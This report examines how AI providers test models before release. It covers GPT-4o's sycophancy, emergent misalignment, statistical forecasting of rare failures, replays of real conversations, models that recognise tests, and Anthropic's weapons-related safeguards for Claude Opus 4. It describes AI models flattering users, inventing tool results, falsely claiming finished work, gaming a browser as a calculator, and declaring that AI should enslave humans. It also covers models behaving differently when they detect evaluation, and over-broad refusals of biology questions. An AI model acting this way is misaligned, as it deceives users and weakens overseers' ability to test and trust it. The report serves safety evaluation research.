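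The other view is that OpenAI knew about this kind of fault but had no release test for it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites 2023 Anthropic research which found that *preference models* often favoured sycophantic answers. These models predict which answers people will like, and often supply the reward signal in training. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and OpenAI was researching mirroring of users and emotional reliance, but none of this had become part of the release process.

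Users also gave signs of a problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March from people having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT. These emails are weaker evidence, since at the time they could easily have been read as praise.

The evidence mostly favours the second view. OpenAI could not have known that this mix of changes would lead the model to flatter users, but it could have measured flattery in the finished candidate without knowing that. Such a test was feasible, because OpenAI was using one by August.

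A provider can't test for every fault that researchers have described, and it is easy to pick out the one that mattered in hindsight. But the Model Spec already listed behaviours that OpenAI considered important, and the testers' unease was a reason to look more closely at this model. A delay of a week or two to investigate would have been a minor disruption compared with a public withdrawal.

### Behaviour as a reason to block a launch

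OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to block launches based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to spot checks, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

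The commitment to block launches addresses the mistake OpenAI made in April, when it gave more weight to quantitative results than to people's warnings. However, OpenAI did not specify how many testers must object, or how strongly, so managers under pressure to release could still decide that a particular doubt was too vague. OpenAI's decision in 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of faults in its behaviour is some evidence that the policy affects what it releases.

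The first published results came with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI had scored the model's answers for sycophancy in conversations resembling real use and used the score as a reward signal in training. In offline tests, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common with the fast model than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

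These are large improvements, but OpenAI gave no absolute rate, so it is unclear how often users still received sycophantic answers. Training a model on a sycophancy score can also teach it to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the scoring method detects. The results from real traffic are more convincing than the offline ones because OpenAI did not choose the conversations in advance, but they also depend on the scoring.

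OpenAI then concentrated on the most harmful consequences. The *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts, which reduced the answers that fell short of OpenAI's standards by 65–80%. OpenAI also added test sets for answers that encourage unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT and for conversations about mental health. By GPT-5.1, it was reporting offline tests on very long and difficult conversations, along with measurements from live use, which could show how common a problem was and whether users' behaviour was changing.

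OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to look for faults without writing a test for each one. Researchers take recent real conversations, remove the old model's last answer and have the new model write another. They then search the new answers for unfamiliar problems and count the familiar ones. This method might have caught the April 2025 fault, since the flattery was common enough for users to notice within days.

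The counts can still be wrong for the harms most closely related to flattery. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would encourage emotional reliance in 10.6 of every 100,000 answers. The measured rate after release was 32.1, compared with 12.6 for GPT-5.2. A provider relying on the forecast would have expected little change from GPT-5.2, but the rate more than doubled. The researchers tracked 20 behaviours, including emotional reliance and the reinforcement of delusions, but sycophancy was not a category of its own.

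OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports tests in which a simulated user holds a long conversation with the model, responding to what it writes. Such tests are suited to finding faults that build up gradually, such as a growing dependence on the chatbot. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. But the card's sections on model safety, health, hallucinations and alignment have no separate heading for sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for it as promised, but good results on emotional reliance would not show whether the model praises a bad business plan.

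### A result that experts did not expect

A discovery from February 2025 is a better example of a fault that nobody foresaw. The AI safety researcher Owain Evans and colleagues reported that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. They call this *emergent misalignment*.

The researchers used *fine-tuning*, further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Some examples were computer programs with security flaws, and others were numbers with evil associations. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study, reports that the fine-tuned models gave sexist answers, encouraged users to harm themselves and declared that AI should enslave humans. The effect appeared in several models and was particularly strong in GPT-4o.

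Before publishing, the team described the experiment to experts without revealing the outcome and asked them to predict it. The experts did not expect what the team had found. Evans told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he knew of no theory or argument that had predicted it either. He called the survey "little", so it does not rule out that some experts would have guessed correctly. It is still better evidence than people's recollections, because the respondents answered before they knew the result. Nobody ran a similar survey about the GPT-4o update, but researchers had already described sycophancy in print.

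A provider would be unlikely to train a model on harmful examples deliberately, but flawed code could get into its training data by accident. The provider would probably test the model's code, but might not think to test its attitude to people. One precaution is to repeat a broad set of behavioural tests after any fine-tuning, however narrow. A provider could do this without knowing about emergent misalignment, as long as it did not assume that narrow training has only narrow effects.

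Later work has made the problem somewhat easier to anticipate. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans reports that the effect is stronger in GPT-4.1 and also occurs in reasoning models and in models not yet trained on human preferences. Evans hypothesises that it arises because fine-tuning rewards malicious behaviour in one area while nothing maintains good behaviour elsewhere.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage is much worse on some questions than on others. They could partly predict which questions would be most affected by using the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing a question, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning. A provider might eventually use such signals to decide where to test first, but Zhang and colleagues knew to look for them only because the earlier team had already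 found the fault.

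## Predicting rare failures from a limited number of tests

Users noticed the flattery in GPT-4o within days because it was common. A few thousand tests before release would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers, but a popular chatbot would produce it many times a day. Researchers have tried to forecast such failures by extrapolating from the queries most likely to cause them, and by replaying large numbers of past conversations through a new model.

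### What a clean set of tests rules out

Suppose a model fails at random in a fraction p of its answers. The chance that n independent tests produce no failures is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n tests with no failures, a provider can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at 100 million queries |
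|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below this bound, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. The file agent's provider tolerates one permanent loss per million clean-ups, so it would need three million tests without a permanent loss to show that it meets this limit.

The same caution applies when a company reports no failures. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in one test, against 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A 0% result would be compatible with a true rate of 3% if it came from 100 runs, or 0.3% if it came from 1,000. Either rate would still be far below 48%. OpenAI warns in GPT-6 Astra's system card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

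The bound also holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. Ten thousand prompts written from a hundred templates may cover little more than a hundred situations. Testers also tend to choose difficult or adversarial prompts, and ordinary users phrase things differently. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that wording alone can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. They had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without designing the rewordings to trick the tested model. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

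Many tests also record only one answer to each prompt, although a model can answer the same prompt in different ways. Angell and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. The model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when they sampled one answer to each, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when they sampled 10,000 answers to each.

### Extrapolating from the most dangerous queries

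A pass or fail result discards the information in this variation between answers. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one answer to it shows the bad behaviour. Two queries may both have produced ten safe answers, but if one has an elicitation probability of 1 in 50 and the other 1 in a billion, the provider should worry about the first. Much of the risk in a large release comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the researchers forecast how high these probabilities will be as the number of queries grows.

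Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. With 1,000 test queries, a provider can estimate Q(100) and, more roughly, Q(1,000), but it has no direct measurement of Q(100,000). Jones and colleagues fill the gap with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that describes how the largest values in a sample behave. They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

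ψ = −log(−log p)

They then assume that the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one of three standard shapes for extremes. Under this assumption, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ lies on a straight line at the top of the range:

log(share above ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Setting the share to 1/n and converting the score back into a probability gives the forecast:

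Q(n) = exp(−exp((log n + b)/a))

Here a is negative, so Q(n) rises with n. Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, −log Q(n) shrinks by the same proportion. In this invented example for the file agent, it shrinks by a quarter at each step:

| Number of requests | Chance that the agent fails on the worst one | How the provider knows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Measurement |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Measurement |
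| 10,000 | 1 in 180 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 50 | Forecast |

The provider may never have seen a failure in ordinary testing, but it now expects that 100,000 customer requests will include one on which the agent fails about 2% of the time. From the same curve, it can estimate the chance of at least one failure if the agent answers each request once. This is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the chance of failure on request i. For example, if each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

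To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues needed sets of queries large enough to contain rare results but small enough to measure in full. They chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 queries for each, all seeking instructions for making it. They then used 100, 500 or 1,000 of these queries to forecast how dangerous the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be, and compared the forecast with the measured value. They tested two Claude models and their base models. As a baseline, they fitted a simpler log-normal curve to all the test queries instead of only the top ten.

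| What they forecast | Average error, top-ten method | Average error, log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of queries above a set danger level | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test queries | 20-fold | 300-fold |

A minority of very bad forecasts raises the average error to 50-fold, but for the worst query, 72% of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth. A forecast that is too low gives the provider false confidence, and the top-ten method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve.

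In most of these experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence. This takes little compute, but it leaves out the many other ways a model could word the same instructions. In a smaller and more realistic check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they generated 100 to 500 answers per query and searched them for a keyword that signaled a harmful answer. Their forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. They also forecast whether unusual system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, with an average error of 5 percentage points.

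The worst-query forecasts covered up to 900 times as many queries as the tests, and the forecasts of at least one failure covered as many as 500,000 queries. Going from 1,000 tests to 100 million queries a day would mean extending the line 100,000-fold. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but they did not check, and a line fitted to ten points can be badly wrong when extended that far. The method reduces the number of tests a provider needs, but it assumes that test queries come from the same mix as real ones, so the tests still have to be realistic.

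### Estimating rare failures with fewer samples

Measuring an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 by sampling the model directly takes tens of thousands of answers to a single query. Angell and colleagues developed a method that needs fewer answers and covers every harmful answer, not just one chosen sentence. They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample answers from this unsafe version, and correct for the alteration. For example, if the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure.

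In tests by Angell and colleagues, importance sampling matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000. Their method requires access to the model's weights, so it suits providers better than outside testers. They tried it only on fairly small models that answered single questions without extended reasoning.

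*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. To estimate how often a model writes extremely long replies, a program keeps the prompts that produced the longest ones, searches similar prompts for even longer replies, and repeats this in stages. If one prompt in ten passes each stage, six stages are enough to estimate the probability of a one-in-a-million event. The program needed as few as 200 queries, and the tested models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

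But a mathematical procedure assembles the prompts, and no customer would type them. Eshra and colleagues therefore offer the results as a common way to compare models, not as estimates of failure rates in use. The search also works only for failures that vary by degree, such as an answer being too long. An agent either deletes the only copy of a file or doesn't, so the program would have no near misses to guide its search.

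### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's replays start from realistic use. Its researchers described the method in December 2025 as *production evaluations*, and a larger team tested a more developed version, called *deployment simulation*, in 2026. An automated grader counts misbehaviour in the replayed answers before release and in real traffic afterwards, so OpenAI can check every forecast against what happened.

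Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For three releases, they made their forecasts in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts in advance, revised them after release when they improved the method, and finalised them before looking at the observed rates. The table shows rates for six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 answers.

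| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Claiming to have finished work when it has not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Writing hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting facts as true while its reasoning indicates otherwise | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
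| Using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for tool results was only 4% too low, even though the rate had tripled since GPT-5.2. The forecast for the last row, which OpenAI calls *calculator hacking*, was 21 times too low and predicted a fall, but the rate rose. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product. They estimate that without those differences the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI has since fixed what the researchers suspect was the main cause.

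When the rate of a problem changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. In 13 of these cases, the team could compare the replays with OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The replays were right 12 times and the usual tests 7 times.

The replays were less convincing at predicting the rates themselves. The simplest forecast is that a new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the replays were more accurate than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories but no more accurate on average. Rates changed substantially in 11 categories, and the replays were more accurate in 8 of those, but a provider doesn't know before release which categories will change substantially.

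Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased agent work on real files could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead had another language model imitate the tools' replies, giving it the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies and access to read-only network services. When a GPT-5.4-based judge tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones, it picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The rate was 11.6% when the imitating model had none of these aids. Sify, a technology site, reports that OpenAI later simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra. That model drew about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol.

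Outside auditors cannot access a company's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.4-fold, which is surprisingly low for such old data, compared with 1.75-fold for OpenAI's own recent data.

### Failures without a name, and uses that change

Someone has to define a failure before anyone can count it. Jones and colleagues need a rule for deciding whether an answer shows the behaviour, and OpenAI's graders need a written description of it. But with replays, a provider can also search the new answers for unfamiliar problems. Calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of replayed answers would have revealed it before release. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because they ran the search afterwards and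 the fault was fairly common.

The search can also miss rare faults. When Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, they found no new kind of misalignment. They calculated that the search should have found any that occurred in more than about 0.003% of cases, assuming it never misses a fault that appears at least ten times. At 100 million queries a day, a fault just below that rate would occur nearly 3,000 times a day. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays.

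Past conversations also go out of date. If a new version of the file agent can share folders and earlier versions could not, no old conversation will contain a request to share one. Williams and colleagues found that, even without new features, misbehaviour rates typically varied more while one model was in service than between one model and the next, though the largest changes came with new models. Some of that variation came from changes OpenAI made to its system prompts. Attackers will also adjust their queries to whatever the new model lets through, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge.

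### Models that recognise a test

Tests are a poor guide to real use if a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use *evaluation awareness*. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Each model was scored by how often it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than those companies' older ones.

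The gap was wider for OpenAI's own tests. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

Realistic tests remove most of this difference. On replayed conversations, all three of the team's measures of awareness were within 2.6 times their level in real use. One measure was how often the model wrote in its reasoning that it was in an alignment test. This happened in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from conventional alignment tests. But the team replayed GPT-5.2's own conversations, which probably seemed more natural to it than a predecessor's would have.

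Li and colleagues found that every model they tested rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use, and the difference remained after they replaced up to nine of the last messages in a conversation. An auditor who replays one company's conversations through another company's model could therefore misjudge how realistic the test is.

More recent models often mention, unprompted, that they are being tested. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found such remarks in 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% from GPT-5.6 Sol. Forkast gives a figure of 41.1% for GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. These figures show no steady trend, and a low one may be misleading because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found signs of recognition in the internal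 activations of all six open-weight models it examined. In the Olmo models, these signs were present even before the training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

The effect of this recognition on behaviour is less certain. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models, but that this had "only modest behavioral effects" so far. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of some alignment tests. Ivanov noted in a forum post that Apollo gave this awareness as a reason it could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6.

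Models also mistake real situations for tests. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which Claude models, told they were in a simulation, reached real organisations' systems. At that rate, a batch of 10,000 runs would have about an 80% chance of containing no incidents.

Replays are realistic only for situations that already occur in ordinary use, and customers' chats will rarely show how a model behaves when it discovers a chance to escape oversight. Testers have to stage such scenes, and models recognise staged scenes most easily. In conventional alignment tests, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen or graded in 62% to 76% of samples, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

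### Which unknown risks the forecasts can reach

These methods are most useful for a danger that the provider has identified but not measured. The file agent's provider could replay past clean-ups to count the more common wrong deletions, then extrapolate from the riskiest requests to estimate how often the rarer wrong deletions would happen. The provider could probably distinguish a failure rate of one in a thousand from one in a million, but could not reliably tell whether the agent was just above or just below its limit, because even the better forecasts are commonly off by a factor of three or more.

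Replays can reveal failures that nobody has imagined, which an extrapolation from a defined behaviour would miss. For example, a replay could reveal that the agent makes a locked folder public, if past customers had locked folders, the simulated tools let the agent change sharing settings, and the grader noticed the change. If this happened only once in ten million clean-ups, replays would probably miss it and the provider would learn of it from a customer.

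The methods barely cover harms that arise from how people use a system at scale. Jones and colleagues forecast behavior over more queries, but they assume the mix of queries stays the same. If thousands of firms stop keeping backups, each wrong deletion does more damage, even if the agent makes no more mistakes than forecast.

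## Claude Opus 4: safeguards adopted because a danger could not be ruled out

Even careful testing can leave a provider unsure whether a model is dangerous, as Anthropic found before it released Claude Opus 4. From its tests, Anthropic could no longer confirm that the model was safely below the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it had not established that the model had crossed that threshold either. It released the model on 22 May 2025 with the stronger safeguards that its policy required for models above the threshold. That July, OpenAI likewise applied its safeguards for high biological capability to ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

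### Reversing the burden of proof

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Earlier Claude models had ASL-2 protections, such as training to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 added stronger defences against misuse and theft of the model's weights. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model reaches the threshold for weapons if it can "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical education in obtaining, making or using them.

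The policy required the higher level for any model that reached the threshold. Anthropic explained when it announced the release that the policy also required this level for any model the company had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below the threshold. Under this rule, the file agent's provider would require approval for changes to sharing settings until tests showed that the agent could not make them.

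The main argument for this rule is that leaving out safeguards Opus 4 needed might help somebody start a pandemic, while adding safeguards it did not need would only waste some computing power and inconvenience some biologists. Anthropic's practical reasons were that it wanted the protections ready before a model definitely required them and that it expected the first version to need a lot of correction. A clear answer might also have taken a long time, because a model's status takes longer to determine as the model gets closer to a threshold. Anthropic was still evaluating Opus 4 on the day of its release.

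### Tests that stopped giving a clear answer

Most of Anthropic's tests were *rule-out* evaluations, in which a low enough score shows that a model lacks a dangerous ability. *Rule-in* evaluations, which are meant to show that a model has the ability, are harder to run because they usually need human participants. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 also covers Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released on the same day under ASL-2.

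| Test | Level that mattered | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices planning how to obtain a biological weapon | Up to 2.8 times the score without AI is acceptable | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| First long virology task, five attempts | Below 50% rules the danger out, above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Second long virology task, five attempts | The same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | More than 80% of the 33 questions | 17 | 17 |
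| Virology questions with images | The experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Conversations with biosecurity specialists | No fixed limit | Substantially more risk in some areas | Some improvement, but not enough to increase harm |

The results for Opus 4 were mixed. It crossed the rule-in level on one virology task, but it outperformed experts on slightly fewer weapons questions than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did. The questions with images were no longer informative, since Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts on them. Several outside testers reported that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

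In the planning trial, participants in groups of 8 to 10 each had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% without AI, 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4. Every plan contained critical failures.

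Anthropic's analysis suggested that a fivefold improvement would create significant extra risk and that anything up to 2.8-fold would be acceptable. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out the danger. That was reasonable with groups this small. If the internet-only group had averaged 20% instead of 25%, which is well within the stated margin of 13 points, the improvement would have been more than threefold. The trial also had little chance of showing a significant extra risk, because with the internet-only group at 25%, even perfect plans would have been only a fourfold improvement.

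The trial measured only writing, but making a weapon also takes materials, persistence and practical laboratory skill. Anthropic called such trials substantially weaker substitutes for real situations and was unsure how much of a barrier the need for practical skill would be.

### Safeguards aimed at a narrow set of topics

The main new safeguard was a set of *classifiers*, separate language models that read users' messages and Claude's answers and block certain content as it appears. To train them, Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that divided uses into prohibited ones, clearly acceptable ones, and those that could be acceptable but are relevant to weapons. It then used the constitution to generate artificial examples of each kind. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

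Anthropic focused on *universal jailbreaks*, ways of wording requests that reliably get past both the model's training and the classifiers. Its experts thought most of the added danger would come from long projects that require repeated help, so a trick that works once would be of limited use. The company accepted that a user might still extract a single fact that is easy to find elsewhere.

Anthropic expected people to find weaknesses in the safeguards, so it set up ways to detect and fix them. Slower monitoring software checks conversations afterwards, a bounty programme pays people who report universal jailbreaks, and outside firms watch forums and black markets for other jailbreaks. When Anthropic learns of a new jailbreak, it has a language model write many variations and trains a classifier on them. It expects this process to take days to weeks and to work best against attacks that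 resemble the known one. Before the release, the bounty programme and other red teaming had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic said it had identified fixes for them.

Classifiers offer no protection once somebody has stolen the weights, so ASL-3 also included more than 100 new security controls. To get temporary access to the weights, an employee must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, though these limits were still preliminary in May 2025. The weights are a very large file, so a thief would need a long time to copy them out under such limits, which would give security staff a chance to notice. Security staff made up 5.2% of employees, just above the 5% minimum that Anthropic had anticipated.

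### What the safeguards cost

Anthropic initially published little data on the safeguards' drawbacks. Its activation report describes the extra computation as "moderate" without giving a number. The system card reports that Opus 4 refused 0.07% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, compared with 0.45% for Sonnet 3.7, but these results are for the model itself, and Anthropic gives no separate figure with the new classifiers on. The evidence of a benefit is clearer. When Anthropic reran its biology prompts with the classifiers, they blocked every harmful answer that the model had given. But these were simple, direct requests, so the result is weak evidence of how well the classifiers would stop skilled attackers.

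The classifiers can also block biologists doing legitimate work. Anthropic offered exemptions to organisations it had vetted, which helps an established laboratory more than a student.

The effect of safeguards on harmless requests became much more visible with Claude Fable 5, a stronger model released in June 2026. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to an older, less capable model. Some users with harmless requests had sessions stop mid-task. Anthropic accepted many false alarms because it had found that Fable 5 could beat experts at some biology tasks and give a would-be weapon maker "significant uplift". In August it rewrote the classifiers' rules, which reduced the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85% in testing, according to *Improving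 Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026).

This history makes precaution look more burdensome than it did in May 2025. It also supports Anthropic's argument for starting early, because even after a year of practice the company needed two months to correct rules that were far too broad.

### Novices in a real laboratory

A month after the release of Opus 4, researchers began a trial to answer the question that Anthropic's planning trial had left open. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks resembling those needed to produce a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4.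 Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use.

Of the 77 people who had AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the people who had AI rated AI as less helpful at the end than near the beginning.

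The trial can't show that Anthropic's concern was unfounded. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers combined all the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62. People with AI also got further, with a higher share of them completing 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

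The developers' classifiers were switched off for the trial, so it measured how much the models could help, not whether the safeguards worked. Because the trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, the participants' success rates are a poor guide to real attempts. However, many participants used the AI clumsily, and 40% never showed it a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, particularly as models and users' skills improve.

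Results were very different for tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. Almost 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Only 11% of participants used Opus 4, so this finding is weak evidence about its new classifiers.

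Together, the studies suggest that models from mid-2025 helped novices much more with knowledge and planning than with laboratory work. Opus 4 may well have been below Anthropic's threshold. But Anthropic had no comparable laboratory evidence when it made its decision, and even the 2026 trial could not rule out a substantial effect.

### Later models and a second threshold

In September 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treated that model as having reached the lower threshold, which covers known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The protections were therefore in place before Anthropic concluded that a model needed them, though the later finding does not prove that Opus 4 had reached the threshold 16 months earlier.

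The higher threshold concerns new kinds of weapons that could cause a disaster at least as bad as COVID-19. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines it as a model's ability to replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed this threshold. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the publicly available Fable 5.2, but with looser biology and cybersecurity safeguards for vetted organisations.

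*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the evidence from the system card. Teams of specialists used the model on difficult research problems, and 27 of 32 participants said they could not have done the work without it in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were.

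Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentaries on AI releases, agreed with Anthropic's judgement but complained that nobody outside the company knew what score would have changed it. He also doubted that this method would predict a sudden jump in ability, because each model improves a little on the last until someone finds a way around its remaining weaknesses. This doubt is serious because the feasibility scores measure what these teams achieved in 16 hours, and a more patient team might get more out of the same model.

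### Where precaution starts and stops

No test can prove that a model is harmless, so a company could in theory apply the "cannot rule out" rule to any model, or to none. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg asked how exactly Anthropic had reached its conclusion about Opus 4. The question is fair because Sonnet 4 also scored between the rule-out and rule-in levels on both virology tasks, which called for further evaluation, and the version Anthropic tested in the planning trial was earlier and probably weaker. Anthropic still ruled out the need for ASL-3 for Sonnet 4.

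The decision depended partly on judgement. The policy required a model to be "sufficiently far" below the threshold, but Anthropic had admitted in October 2024 that it could not confidently predict the size of its safety margin with its methods. It also, understandably, keeps some of its test limits and results secret. An internal team criticised the evidence, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made the decision.

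Even so, the decision was not arbitrary. Opus 4 did better than Sonnet 4 in the planning trial, on both virology tasks and in the specialists' assessment, so if only one of the two models was to get the stricter safeguards, Opus 4 was the right one. An outside body with access to the secret results could check whether Anthropic set the threshold for those safeguards in the right place.

A more basic limitation is that only a danger Anthropic had already thought of could trigger the safeguards. The threshold included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Anthropic's own tests concentrated on biology, and it relied on government partners for much of the rest. The first classifiers screened only for biological weapons. These tests and classifiers would not have detected the flattery in GPT-4o or stopped a file agent from making a folder public. The security controls protect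 against somewhat more, because preventing theft of the model's weights prevents any harm the thieves could have caused with them, including harms nobody has imagined.

### A policy the company can rewrite

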